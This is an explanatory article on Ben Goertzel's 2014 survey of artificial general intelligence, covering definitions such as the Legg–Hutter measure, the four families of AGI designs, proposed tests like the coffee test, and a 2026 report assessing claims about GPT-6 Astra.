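# Ben Goertzel's 2014 survey of artificial general intelligence: its map of the field, its expectations and what followed

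## What was the survey, and what did it mean by general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means software or hardware with general intelligence comparable to or greater than that of humans. The term also refers to the research field that tries to build it. On 30 December 2014, the field's own journal published a 48-page review of the work so far by Ben Goertzel, the researcher who had done most to spread the term. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) reviewed rival definitions of general intelligence, sorted existing designs into four families, and asked how anyone could tell that a machine had reached the goal or come part of the way. The journal had accepted the paper on 15 March. That issue of the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence (2014) contained only one other article, which suggests that the field was small.

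The founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s wanted machines with the general intelligence of people, long before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed. Several large projects with that aim failed, and in the 1970s and 1980s most researchers turned to special-purpose solutions for specific problems. Pei Wang of Temple University places the return of general-purpose work at roughly 2004 to 2007 in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction he still updates (Wang, 2007).

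The term "artificial general intelligence" spread through a book that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began compiling in 2001. In August 2002 the book's working title was still *Real AI*, but a chapter written for it, *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), already used both the term and its abbreviation. Goertzel (2023) writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that the final title came out of discussions with contributors, including Peter Voss, Wang and the future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. He also acknowledges that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 article on AI and nanotechnology. Bibliographies usually date the book to 2007, though Wang gives 2006 and Goertzel 2005.

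About 40 researchers came to a workshop in 2006. Mainstream AI researchers did not share their outlook, so they started their own conferences in 2008, a journal in 2009 and a society, which publishes the journal. They still had some contact with the mainstream. At the AGI Conference in August 2014, Goertzel gave the introduction, and then Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), gave the keynote.

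Goertzel had a stake in the field he surveyed. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists his leadership of OpenCog, an open-source project that combines symbolic, neural and evolutionary methods and belongs to one of the survey's four families. Goertzel and Pennachin had likewise included their own Novamente AI Engine among the projects described in the book they edited, *Artificial General Intelligence*. The field was so small that there was probably no survey by someone without a project. Still, Goertzel's stake matters for one of his main claims, about how AGI differs from the rest of AI.

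### Narrow AI and the core AGI hypothesis

The survey defines AGI in one sentence, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces in a list of rival definitions. Roughly, an AGI system is an engineered intelligence that has a broad scope and can generalise what it has learned to "various goals and contexts". Scope and generalisation are different properties, since a program with a stored answer for each of a million tasks has broad scope but can't generalise.

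Narrow AI, by contrast, is designed for one task or a small set of tasks. If the task or its setting changes a little, people usually have to reprogram the system before it works again. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that Garry Kasparov would remain a formidable chess player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until people had reworked it.

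In a 2007 volume, Wang and Goertzel wrote that an AGI must have the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience", but need not actually solve every kind. Any system with finite resources will be better at some things than at others. Goertzel and Monroe observe in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that people are much cleverer in three-dimensional space than they would be in seventeen dimensions. They consider a totally general intelligence a fiction, though perhaps a useful one for mathematics.

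So the difference between narrow and general intelligence is a matter of degree in at least some respects, but Goertzel holds that there is also a difference in kind. The core AGI hypothesis, which Goertzel dates to 2014, is that creating and studying intelligences with sufficiently broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying narrower ones. Human-level scope is the example of "sufficiently broad", and there is no exact threshold. The hypothesis is about the research as much as the finished machine, so it would be wrong if someone reached AGI by accumulating ordinary narrow research, even if the result looked nothing like its predecessors.

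Two findings together would be good evidence for the hypothesis. The first is that narrow systems keep improving at their own tasks without getting better at unfamiliar ones, and that joining many of them together produces only a longer list of tasks. The second is that the systems that do generalise depend on something that researchers building narrow systems had no reason to develop.

The hypothesis could fail in two ways. First, a method developed for a limited job might become general through steady improvement. Goertzel attributes this expectation to newer AGI enthusiasts who came to the subject through the success of deep neural networks, while most of the older conference community worked under some version of the hypothesis. Second, human intelligence itself might have no general core. In a 2023 talk, reprinted in part in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), Goertzel recalled understanding why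 some researchers suspected that human-level AGI was "just a grab bag of narrow tricks" that had been useful in evolution.

Large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further to carry out tasks, look like evidence for the first kind of failure. Goertzel answered in 2023 that the LLMs of the time were still narrow. Their scope was broader than any one person's, but it was limited to tasks already exemplified on the internet. This answer saves the hypothesis from an obvious counterexample, but it also means that breadth no longer counts against the hypothesis, which now depends almost entirely on how systems handle problems unlike those in their training data. That can at least be tested, since some problems had no known solution when the data was collected.

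Goertzel had a stake in this hypothesis. If it is true, commercial success with narrow systems shows little about who is closest to AGI, and the small groups designing systems specifically for general intelligence, including his own OpenCog project, were working on the part that mattered. His stake doesn't make the hypothesis wrong, but it is a reason to want the evidence spelled out.

### Doing the work, or having the abilities

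The survey's abstract mentions mathematical, engineering and biology-inspired approaches to defining AGI. Goertzel's 2023 paper, which partly reuses a 2015 encyclopedia article, divides the approaches more finely. Four of its categories (pragmatic, psychological, mathematical and adaptationist) are based on work older than the survey.

The pragmatic approach judges intelligence by useful performance. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, argued that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. He proposed building a system with modest built-in abilities that could learn, or be taught, any of thousands of jobs, rather than automating jobs one at a time. An employer could apply the test of paid work, but it measures intelligence by human work, and a large enough collection of special-purpose programs might pass it through the job-by-job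 automation that Nilsson explicitly rejected.

Psychological definitions describe intelligence in terms of the abilities that underlie performance. Charles Spearman proposed a single general factor, *g*, in 1904, and the "general" in AGI comes from that tradition. Later psychologists divided intelligence into separate kinds. Howard Gardner listed nine, from linguistic to existential. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) draws on this tradition and defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities, including the long-term storage of new memories, and gives each a weight of 10 percent.

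Equal shares are also a choice, and someone who thought learning mattered more than general knowledge would choose different ones. Legg and Hutter raise a deeper worry about tests of this kind. A psychologist who gives a person an IQ test can safely assume that the person is not a collection of specialised programs for answering IQ questions. That assumption may be false for a computer, which could earn a respectable IQ and be almost useless at anything else.

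### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not refer to people. They began with the informal statement that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part mathematically.

An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions in response. An environment is whatever produces those observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which two coins are tossed and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins after a correct guess. A sensible player always guesses one, unless experience shows that the coins are biased. Chess fits the same scheme, and so does nearly any other task. The agent's score in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its universal intelligence is then

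Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ an environment and V the agent's expected score. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward stays within that limit. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.

The formula weights environments because there are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter set the weights by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everybody says 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but nobody thinks 58 is the intelligent answer. In the formula, each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight.

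An invented example with only three environments, where K equals 2, 4 and 6, shows how the sum behaves. The specialist performs perfectly in the simplest environment and fails in the other two, while the generalist scores 0.7 in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's score × weight | Generalist's score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 0.250 | 1 × 0.250 = 0.250 | 0.7 × 0.250 = 0.175 |
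| Middling | 4 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.063 = 0.044 |
| Complex | 6 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.016 = 0.011 |
| Total | | | 0.25 | about 0.23 |

The specialist scores higher overall, and the generalist would need about 0.76 in each of the three environments to match it. The real sum has infinitely many terms rather than three, but its weights decrease just as steeply.

In Legg and Hutter's own example, a specialist scores low. Deep Blue excels at chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue fails everywhere else. It therefore scores below a crude learner that only keeps a table of its past actions and their rewards. In the invented case, too, a specialist in the most complex environment would score only 0.016. The formula works less well for a specialist in a simple environment, which can score high because simple environments have large weights.

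A more basic objection to the weighting is that program length depends on the programming language, or in Legg and Hutter's terms on the "reference machine" that runs the program. Suppose that another machine reversed the order, so that the specialist's best environment had K = 6 and the one that had been most complex had K = 2. The generalist would still score 0.23, but the specialist would drop from 0.25 to 0.016, putting the generalist ahead.

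Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines can change program lengths only by a limited amount, because each machine can simulate the other with a program of fixed length. They suggest using only simple reference machines, and they expect the choice to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They admit, however, that the ranking of agents can change and that nobody has found an elegant solution. Goertzel and Monroe were less reassured. They argued in 2017 that the details of the complexity measure may not matter at very large scales, but that real intelligence operates at a medium scale and may consist largely in finding the right language for describing the world. If so, a definition that takes the language as given leaves out much of the problem.

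The formula defines intelligence but doesn't supply a test for it, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter accept this and propose approximating the formula's value with a sample of environments. They do not know how high people would score. Human brains are specialised for the information that human senses deliver, and Legg and Hutter allow that some learning algorithms might score almost as high as people.

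### Goals, resources and Wang's definition

Goertzel kept the general form of the measure but changed what went into it. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) defined intelligence relative to an assumed measure of how simple goals and environments are, to avoid both excessive mathematical generality and excessive attention to human beings. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) proposed "pragmatic general intelligence", an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments given a prior distribution over both. A prior distribution is a set of weights fixed in advance, which can reflect the world the agent has to operate in.

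If the three environments in the invented case are equally common in the agent's world, each has a weight of one third. The specialist now gets 0.33 and the generalist 0.7, which is the result most people would want. The objection still applies because somebody has to choose the prior, but that choice is now explicit.

Goertzel also defined "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", which adjusts the result for the computing resources the agent uses. If the generalist needed ten times as much computation as the specialist, dividing by computation would give it 0.07 against the specialist's 0.33, and the narrow program would be ahead again. Efficiency and generality evidently need separate numbers, and the 2010 paper does include a separate measure of an agent's "degree of generality", meant to distinguish general from narrow AI rigorously.

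The concern with limited resources also appears in Goertzel's informal definition. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes it as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments "using limited computational resources". The 2006 version that Legg and Hutter cite has no such clause. They call resource limits in a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that the limits need no mention if every real system has them, and that if some new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

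Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", and argues that this definition explains many features of thinking and gives AI a sound foundation. On this view, an intelligent system never has enough knowledge, time or memory, and its intelligence lies in how it adapts to its environment despite these limits. Goertzel interprets this to mean that such a system becomes more general as it adapts to a wider class of environments.

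A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block shows how the definitions differ. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter accept that, by their definition, such a table would be highly intelligent if it worked well across a wide enough range of environments, however inefficient it was. On Goertzel's efficient measure, it would score close to zero because it would need enormous computing resources. By Wang's definition, it would not be intelligent at all, because it never adapts and never has to manage without an answer.

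## How did the survey sort the ways of building AGI?

In the survey's abstract, Goertzel describes a "spectrum of designs" with symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist characteristics. The first three names come from *Cognitive architectures* (Duch, Oentaryo and Pasquier, 2008), which sorts systems by the kind of memory they have and the way they learn. Goertzel added the universalist family. The best guide to his view of particular systems at that time is a chapter by Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2013) in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1*, a book they completed six months before the journal accepted the survey. The chapter is about cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs of memories and processes meant to support many mental abilities in one system.

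### Symbols and rules

Symbolic research starts from the hypothesis that minds exist mainly to manipulate symbols, which stand for parts of the world or of the mind itself. An example is Soar, one of the two architectures best known to academics. It stores IF–THEN rules in long-term memory and treats every problem as a search for a route from the present situation to a "goal state".

In each decision cycle, Soar first compares its rules with its working memory, a small store that describes the current situation, and brings in whatever knowledge applies. A decision procedure then uses that knowledge to choose an action.

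In an invented example, a robot has to move a cup from the floor to a high shelf. Soar's working memory contains the facts "cup on floor", "shelf out of reach" and "stool in corner". A rule beginning "IF the cup is on the floor" matches, so the robot picks up the cup. In the next cycle no rule helps, because none connects stools with shelves. Soar then falls back on search methods such as hill-climbing, which tries steps and keeps those that seem to bring the goal closer. It finds that the robot can move the stool, climb it and reach up. A mechanism called chunking then combines these steps into one new rule, so the robot doesn't have to search next time.

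ACT-R, the other well-known architecture, also uses IF–THEN rules, which researchers call production rules. It stores facts separately, and each fact has an activation level that rises and falls according to probabilistic equations. Its developers compare its behaviour with people's keystrokes, eye movements and brain scans. Goertzel and colleagues observed that people used it more to model human psychology than as an AI system. In the Cyc project, trained staff entered millions of pieces of common sense by hand, in logical notation, on the theory that human-level intelligence would become a much easier problem once the collection was large enough.

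The developers of Soar and ACT-R both wanted human-level AGI as well as a model of all human psychology, though neither group thought it was close. Goertzel and colleagues accepted that a symbolic system could in principle compute anything. In practice, they objected, these systems were still weak at learning, creativity and memory for particular episodes after decades of work, and Soar's rules had no built-in way to express uncertainty. Thorisson and Helgason (2012), in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, add that Soar, like most AI architectures, had mostly ignored perception and action. In the invented case, something has to supply the fact "cup on floor" before any rule can match, which may be the hardest part of the job for a robot with a camera.

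### Patterns from raw input

Emergentist designers begin with the camera. They expect abstract thought to arise from many simple interacting units, without anyone writing rules for it.

DeSTIN, an architecture by Itamar Arel and colleagues, consists of identical nodes in layers. Each node in the bottom layer receives input from one small patch of an image and learns a fixed number of patterns that occur there over time, such as an edge sliding to the right. It passes up a belief state, which gives a probability for each pattern it has learned. Nodes in the next layer take these belief states as input and learn regularities among them, so higher nodes cover larger regions. Each node also receives the belief state of the node above it as context.

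A node revises its belief state by this rule:

b′(s′) ∝ Pr(o | s′) × Σ Pr(s′ | s, c) b(s)

Here b is the old belief state and b′ the new one, s and s′ are patterns at the earlier and later moments, o is the node's current observation, and c is the context from above. The sum over all earlier patterns s is the node's prediction before it takes o into account. The other factor adjusts this prediction to fit o, and ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

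Suppose a node can detect only two patterns, an edge moving left and an edge moving right. The image is blurred and slightly favours left, by 0.6 to 0.4. But the node above has detected a ball rolling to the right, so the prediction is 0.2 for left and 0.8 for right. Multiplying gives 0.12 for left and 0.32 for right. After scaling, the probability of right is 0.73, because the context outweighs the blurred image.

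The network doesn't need labelled images. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that, with enough varied scenes, it would form its own categories for trees, chairs and people. DeSTIN also has an action network, which learns from reward signals to do tasks such as telling cups from bowls, but its developers had concentrated on sight and hearing. Hierarchical Temporal Memory also uses a hierarchy to recognise patterns over time. Its developers presented it both as an AI method and as a model of the brain's cortex, and by 2013 they had used it only for vision.

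Developmental robotics applies the emergentist outlook to a whole robot. Researchers give the robot few built-in skills and an inner drive such as curiosity, then let it build a model of the world by exploring. The European project IM-CLEVER used a humanoid robot called iCub. Goertzel and colleagues expected interesting behaviour from such robots, but not the language and reasoning of a preschool child.

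They judged the emergentist approach "philosophically correct but currently pragmatically inadequate". The human brain is an emergentist system, so some design of this kind must be able to work, but nobody had yet produced abstract reasoning or complex language with a purely emergentist system. They thought success would require a detailed understanding of how the brain produces abstract thought, or much better mathematics of self-organising systems. Goertzel repeated the point about reasoning and language almost word for word in 2015, so he presumably held the same view when the survey came out. In 2023 he withdrew part of it, because LLMs, which he considers broadly emergentist, were by then handling complex language well.

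Goertzel was already familiar with deep learning, the method behind LLMs, in 2013. He and his colleagues called it "a more promising framework" for rich sensory data than methods without layers, because the physical world is also hierarchical. Yet they gave it only about two pages, as an introduction to DeSTIN, and discussed it as a technique for perception. They also thought that existing deep networks handled time less easily than space and had to be trained layer by layer. The point about training was already out of date, since Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest with a deep network whose layers they trained all together. The survey's abstract doesn't mention deep learning, which was about to overtake the field.

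### CogPrime and other hybrids

If symbolic systems are poor at perception and emergentist ones are poor at reasoning, it makes sense to try combining them. Nilsson had argued for this at a conference on AI's fiftieth anniversary. He knew of no example of reasoning or language understanding that was best explained by non-symbolic processes alone, but he thought symbol systems needed non-symbolic processes to supplement them.

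The simplest kind of hybrid puts the two parts side by side. CLARION has a symbolic component for explicit knowledge, which a person could state, and a neural network for implicit knowledge, such as a skill. Goertzel and colleagues objected that the two components learned separately and so helped each other too little.

CogPrime, the design behind Goertzel's OpenCog project, is built around a shared knowledge network that several different processes read from and write to. The network is a weighted, labelled hypergraph, in which one link can join any number of items. Items have truth values, which are the system's estimates of how likely they are to be true, and attention values, which indicate how important they are at the moment.

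The second volume of the book ends with a thought experiment in which someone asks a CogPrime system to build something out of blocks that the person hasn't seen before. In a much simplified version, the work might go like this:

1. DeSTIN, which CogPrime borrows for perception, finds the blocks in the camera image and adds them to the network. A language component turns the request into a goal.
2. Probabilistic Logic Networks, the reasoning component, draws uncertain conclusions. If the person has often seen towers and never a bridge, it may infer that a bridge would probably be new.
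3. MOSES, the program-learning component, generates small programs, keeps the better ones and varies them, until one of them stacks the blocks into a bridge that stands.
4. Throughout, a system of attention allocation distributes the limited computing time, so that the other processes work on blocks and bridges rather than everything else in the network.

The processes also have to help each other. For instance, the reasoning component might identify promising programs for MOSES to try. Goertzel calls this mutual help cognitive synergy, and the design depends on it. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports his warning that without synergy the computation would take unreasonably long.

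LIDA is the architecture closest to CogPrime. It is based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory and runs several kinds of memory and processing through one repeating cycle. Goertzel and colleagues thought it only a slight stretch to see CogPrime as an extension of LIDA that adds robot perception and movement at the lower level, and language and reasoning at the higher level, where they found LIDA short on detail.

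They believed that a completed CogPrime could match and potentially surpass the smartest humans, but at the end of 2013 OpenCog contained only part of the design. Their criticism of CLARION therefore compared an existing program with a plan. The plan might have been better, but its main advantage was an interaction between parts that nobody could observe until most of them were running.

### AIXI and the universalists

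A universalist begins with an agent that would be extremely intelligent if it had unlimited computing power, then looks for ways to make it practical. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on prediction. To predict how a sequence of data would continue, Solomonoff considered the programs that could have produced it and gave the most weight to the shortest. Hutter's AIXI extends this method from predicting to acting.

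AIXI treats the world as an unknown program. At each step it keeps every program that would have produced exactly what it has observed so far, given its own past actions. For an agent that looked only one step ahead, the choice of action would be

a* = argmax Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × r(q, a)

where q is one of the remaining programs, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and r(q, a) is the reward it predicts for action a. "Argmax" means the action for which the sum is largest. The real AIXI does the same for whole sequences of future actions and observations. Its weights follow the same rule as those in the Legg–Hutter measure, which explains why it is optimal by that standard.

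Suppose an agent has pulled the left one of two levers three times and won a coin each time. For simplicity, assume that only three programs exist. The wins have ruled out a 2-bit program in which neither lever ever pays. A 3-bit program in which the left lever always pays has a weight of 1/8, and a 5-bit program in which the left lever pays three times and then the right one pays instead has a weight of 1/32. Their probabilities are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, so the agent pulls left again. If it wins nothing, it discards the 3-bit program and switches to the right lever.

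No computer can do this with all possible programs, because there are infinitely many of them and some run forever without producing an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell in advance which ones will. Hutter's variant AIXItl avoids the problem by limiting both the length of the programs and their running time. But there are about 10^30 programs of just 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. A machine that tested a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years to make one decision.

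Practical versions therefore have to consider far fewer possibilities. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues replaced "all programs" with a restricted class of models that predict the next observation from the most recent ones, and sampled possible futures instead of working through them all. Their agent learned simple games, including a small version of Pac-Man. Arthur Franz later showed that several practical machine-learning algorithms are special cases of AIXI's kind of program search. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* describes AIXI as sound in theory and useful as a benchmark, but describes the approximations as too slow for practical use.

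In 2023 Goertzel went further, writing that an approximation clever enough to work would amount to a new approach to AGI in its own right. This seems correct, and it makes the universalist family hard to judge. If such a system worked, its success might be due mostly to shortcuts that do not come from the ideal agent.

The universalist paper *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2012) argues that no combination of limited cognitive functions will add up to universal intelligence, and compares existing cognitive architectures to the mechanical automata that came before computers. This objection applies to symbolic, emergentist and hybrid designs, but it is weaker than it looks because people are not universal in this sense either, and AGI requires only human-level intelligence.

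### Eight categories or four

The four families replaced the eight categories that Pennachin and Goertzel (2007) had used in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. They noted there that most of the ambitious AGI projects up to then had been symbolic. The two schemes match only roughly, and the earlier category "embedded" fits least well.

| Family in the survey | Nearest categories in 2007 |
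|---|---|
| Symbolic | Symbolic; symbolic with a focus on probability or uncertainty |
| Emergentist | Neural nets; evolutionary; artificial life; embedded |
| Hybrid | Integrative |
| Universalist | Program search |

Merging the categories into four families made the scheme easier to remember but hid some important differences. The 2013 chapter groups Soar with NARS, Wang's reasoning system, although NARS was designed around uncertain knowledge and Soar was faulted for handling it badly. The emergentist family combines neural networks with artificial life. By 2014 neural networks were improving much faster than anything else in that group, which would have been easier to see if they had had their own category.

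The families also overlap. Goertzel and colleagues listed ACT-R as symbolic while acknowledging that Duch counted it as a hybrid. By 2023 Goertzel described later versions of Soar as hybrid because neural networks handled their perception and action. DeSTIN is emergentist when it runs alone but part of a hybrid when it runs inside CogPrime. *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach to Heterogenous AGI*, a 2023 paper that adopts the same four families, gives GPT-4 as an example of a hybrid because it can call on the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha. Goertzel sees GPT-4 as an emergentist system with some hybrid aspects.

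One problem with the scheme is that it mixes two criteria. Symbolic, emergentist and hybrid describe what a system is made of, while universalist describes where its designer started. A scaled-down AIXI that contained a neural network could therefore belong to two families. The survey's wording allows for this overlap, since a "spectrum" of designs with various "characteristics" doesn't have to divide into separate groups.

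Other reviewers classified the approaches differently. Vernon, Metta and Sandini used a similar three-way division in 2007 but split the emergent group into connectionist, dynamical and enactive systems. Thorisson and Helgason compared architectures by how much autonomy they have. Florka's *Competing Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, inspired by Wang, uses only two broad categories, one of them for systems built on a single principle. AIXI and NARS might well fall into the same category under that division, although AIXI assumes unlimited resources and NARS assumes that resources are always too scarce.

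Goertzel's own interest is most obvious in the hybrid category. He describes hybrids as an answer to the complementary weaknesses of the other approaches, so a reader who accepts his account of those weaknesses is already close to accepting CogPrime. The 2013 chapter spends about seven pages on symbolic architectures, eight on emergentist ones and more than twenty on hybrids, and it repeatedly compares rival systems with CogPrime. But Goertzel didn't invent the category. Duch and Vernon had both used it, and Nilsson, who had no stake in OpenCog, had argued for combining the two kinds of processing. Goertzel and colleagues were also hard on most other hybrids, including MicroPsi, which they credited with the tight coupling they wanted but considered underdeveloped.

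Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, divides the field into search, approximation and hybrids of the two, and considers hybrids inherently more general. His simplest example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat human champions at the board game Go by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves. AlphaGo's success, which came after the survey, supports combining methods. But it is hardly evidence for the particular combination in Goertzel's CogPrime, because AlphaGo had no shared knowledge network, no probabilistic logic and no system for allocating attention across many kinds of thinking.

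## What tests did it propose, and have machines passed them?

At the end of his discussion of tests, Goertzel suggested that recognizing human-level AGI might be fairly simple. A machine could pass the Turing test, for example, or a robot could graduate from elementary school or university. He thought measuring an unfinished system's progress was more controversial and problematic. He had made the same point in a blog post (Goertzel, 2008).

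### Tests for a finished AGI

Alan Turing proposed the oldest of these tests in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Turing left many details open, so the test has many versions. One of the most demanding was the test for the $100,000 Loebner Prize. According to MIRI, a winner would probably have had to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation and interpret sound and pictures as well as text.

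Goertzel devised the robot student test himself and was already writing about it in 2011. To pass, a robot has to enrol at a university, take classes the way human students do and earn a degree.

The coffee test comes from a 2007 remark by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, that no robot would ever manage to make coffee in a home it had not seen before. Adams, Arel and ten colleagues, including Goertzel, turned this into a test with rules in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). The robot starts at the front door of a home whose occupant has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team. It has to knock, explain why it is there, go in when invited, find the kitchen and the coffee, make a cup to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues thought a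 10-year-old who had practised for a week in various homes could pass in the vast majority of houses.

Nilsson's 2005 employment test is the broadest, since machines would have to be able to do most paid work. Nilsson didn't require employers to replace anyone, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. MIRI suggested listing important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. MIRI ranked this test the hardest of the four and preferred it to the others.

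MIRI also warned that a test can seem decisive until a machine passes it. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, though they allowed that a machine might play chess well by some trick. Their caution proved justified in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing other than play chess.

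### Cognitive synergy and the unfinished machine

Goertzel attributes the difficulty of measuring partial progress to cognitive synergy, the mutual help between parts that CogPrime relies on. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) imagined an AGI that reaches human level with all ten of its critical components, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven. They admitted that the real situation would be less tidy.

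As a rough, invented example, suppose a system has five parts, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and its overall ability is the product of the five qualities. If every part is at 0.9, the overall ability is 0.59. If one part drops to 0.1, the overall ability falls to 0.07, although the average quality falls only to 0.74.

Suppose a team begins with four parts at 0.5 and one at 0.1, and spends years raising the four to 0.9. The result rises from just under 0.01 to 0.07, so a test would show almost no progress. Raising the last part to 0.9 then brings the result to 0.59.

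Goertzel and Wigmore added a stronger assumption, which they called "tricky cognitive synergy". They supposed that for any single task, somebody could build a program that was much simpler than the unfinished AGI and better at the task. They found this plausible because a part that must cooperate with many others is harder to build than one that works alone, as they had seen in their work on OpenCog. If they were right, narrow programs would beat an unfinished AGI on every test, including tests of understanding stories or learning new video games. They listed the coffee test among the tests that many researchers suspected could be gamed, yet the 2012 article, which Goertzel co-wrote, describes the same test as extremely difficult to cheat.

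This argument can shield a project from almost any evidence. A design that is one part short of working and a design that will never work could both score 0.07. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about producing compelling intermediate results, which favours developers with unfinished systems. They denied wanting to avoid testing and said they would love to have a rigorous test to show sceptics and funders. They may well have meant it, but an outsider still can't tell a nearly finished design from one that will never work.

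A team should be able to test some predictions of cognitive synergy long before it has built a full system. If a reasoning component helps a program-learning component, the two together should solve problems that neither can solve alone, or solve other problems with less computation than either would need alone.

Brain injuries also offer some evidence. Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, liked the idea of synergy and commented on the essay that planning depends on several processes working together. But he also mentioned rare symptoms that can follow damage to one small area of the brain. People with such damage often keep most of their other abilities, which we wouldn't expect from the multiplication.

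In the email discussion that followed, Russell Wallace suggested testing a system on many different tasks at once, because a single test reveals little about generality. Goertzel replied that the ranking of systems would then depend on the weight given to each task. He still kept looking for a measure, and Goertzel and Yu (2014) proposed a score called the APIQ in *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment*. The score is based on how well a system handles a standard set of queries about the main aspects of human-like intelligence.

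### The 2012 roadmap

The group that wrote the coffee test rules had met at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 to draw up a roadmap for the field. Adams and colleagues proposed seven scenarios as milestones rather than a single score. The scenarios included learning unfamiliar video games, attending a preschool, working through the grade-school reading curriculum and joining a high-school class. The group arranged them by stages of child development, ending with Nilsson's employment goal. It set no order for the abilities because some projects start with perception and others with language and logic, and any fixed order would have favoured one approach.

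Each scenario includes tasks that test particular abilities. In one task for the virtual preschool, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. To answer correctly, it must keep Sam's beliefs separate from the facts.

The group listed 14 broad areas of ability and suggested a rough way to measure progress. Doing well, in several scenarios, on tasks covering 25 percent of these areas would be interesting progress, 50 percent would be very substantial progress, and 90 percent would mean the system was almost there. Goertzel endorsed this scale and cognitive synergy within about a year of each other, but the two are hard to reconcile, because a system lacking a tenth of the abilities would count as nearly finished on this scale.

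A long list of tasks also encourages developers to build what the group called the "big switch statement", a program that picks the right specialist for each task. To prevent this, the group proposed broad families of tasks in surroundings that nobody had fixed in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2026 proposal for a "Turing-AGI Test", has a similar safeguard because the judge designs the tasks.

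### The AGI Society's report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which publishes the journal in which Goertzel's survey appeared, responded on 10 September with a report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society noted that neither statement included a definition, a test or a threshold.

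The society also noted that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra with a long list of proposed ones. The list includes all four tests described above and newer ones, such as a ten-task test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would accept eight successes as strong evidence of generality. A table lists what each test evaluates and Astra's results. The entry for both the Turing test and the Lovelace Test is "Prior GPT evidence", which suggests that the evidence comes from earlier models. The Lovelace Test is meant to show whether a system can create something that its designers can't explain from its design.

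The report finds evidence for Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but the model had not yet been directly evaluated on others. It also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. The society, writing just after its publication, called the proof a proposed solution that still faced independent scrutiny.

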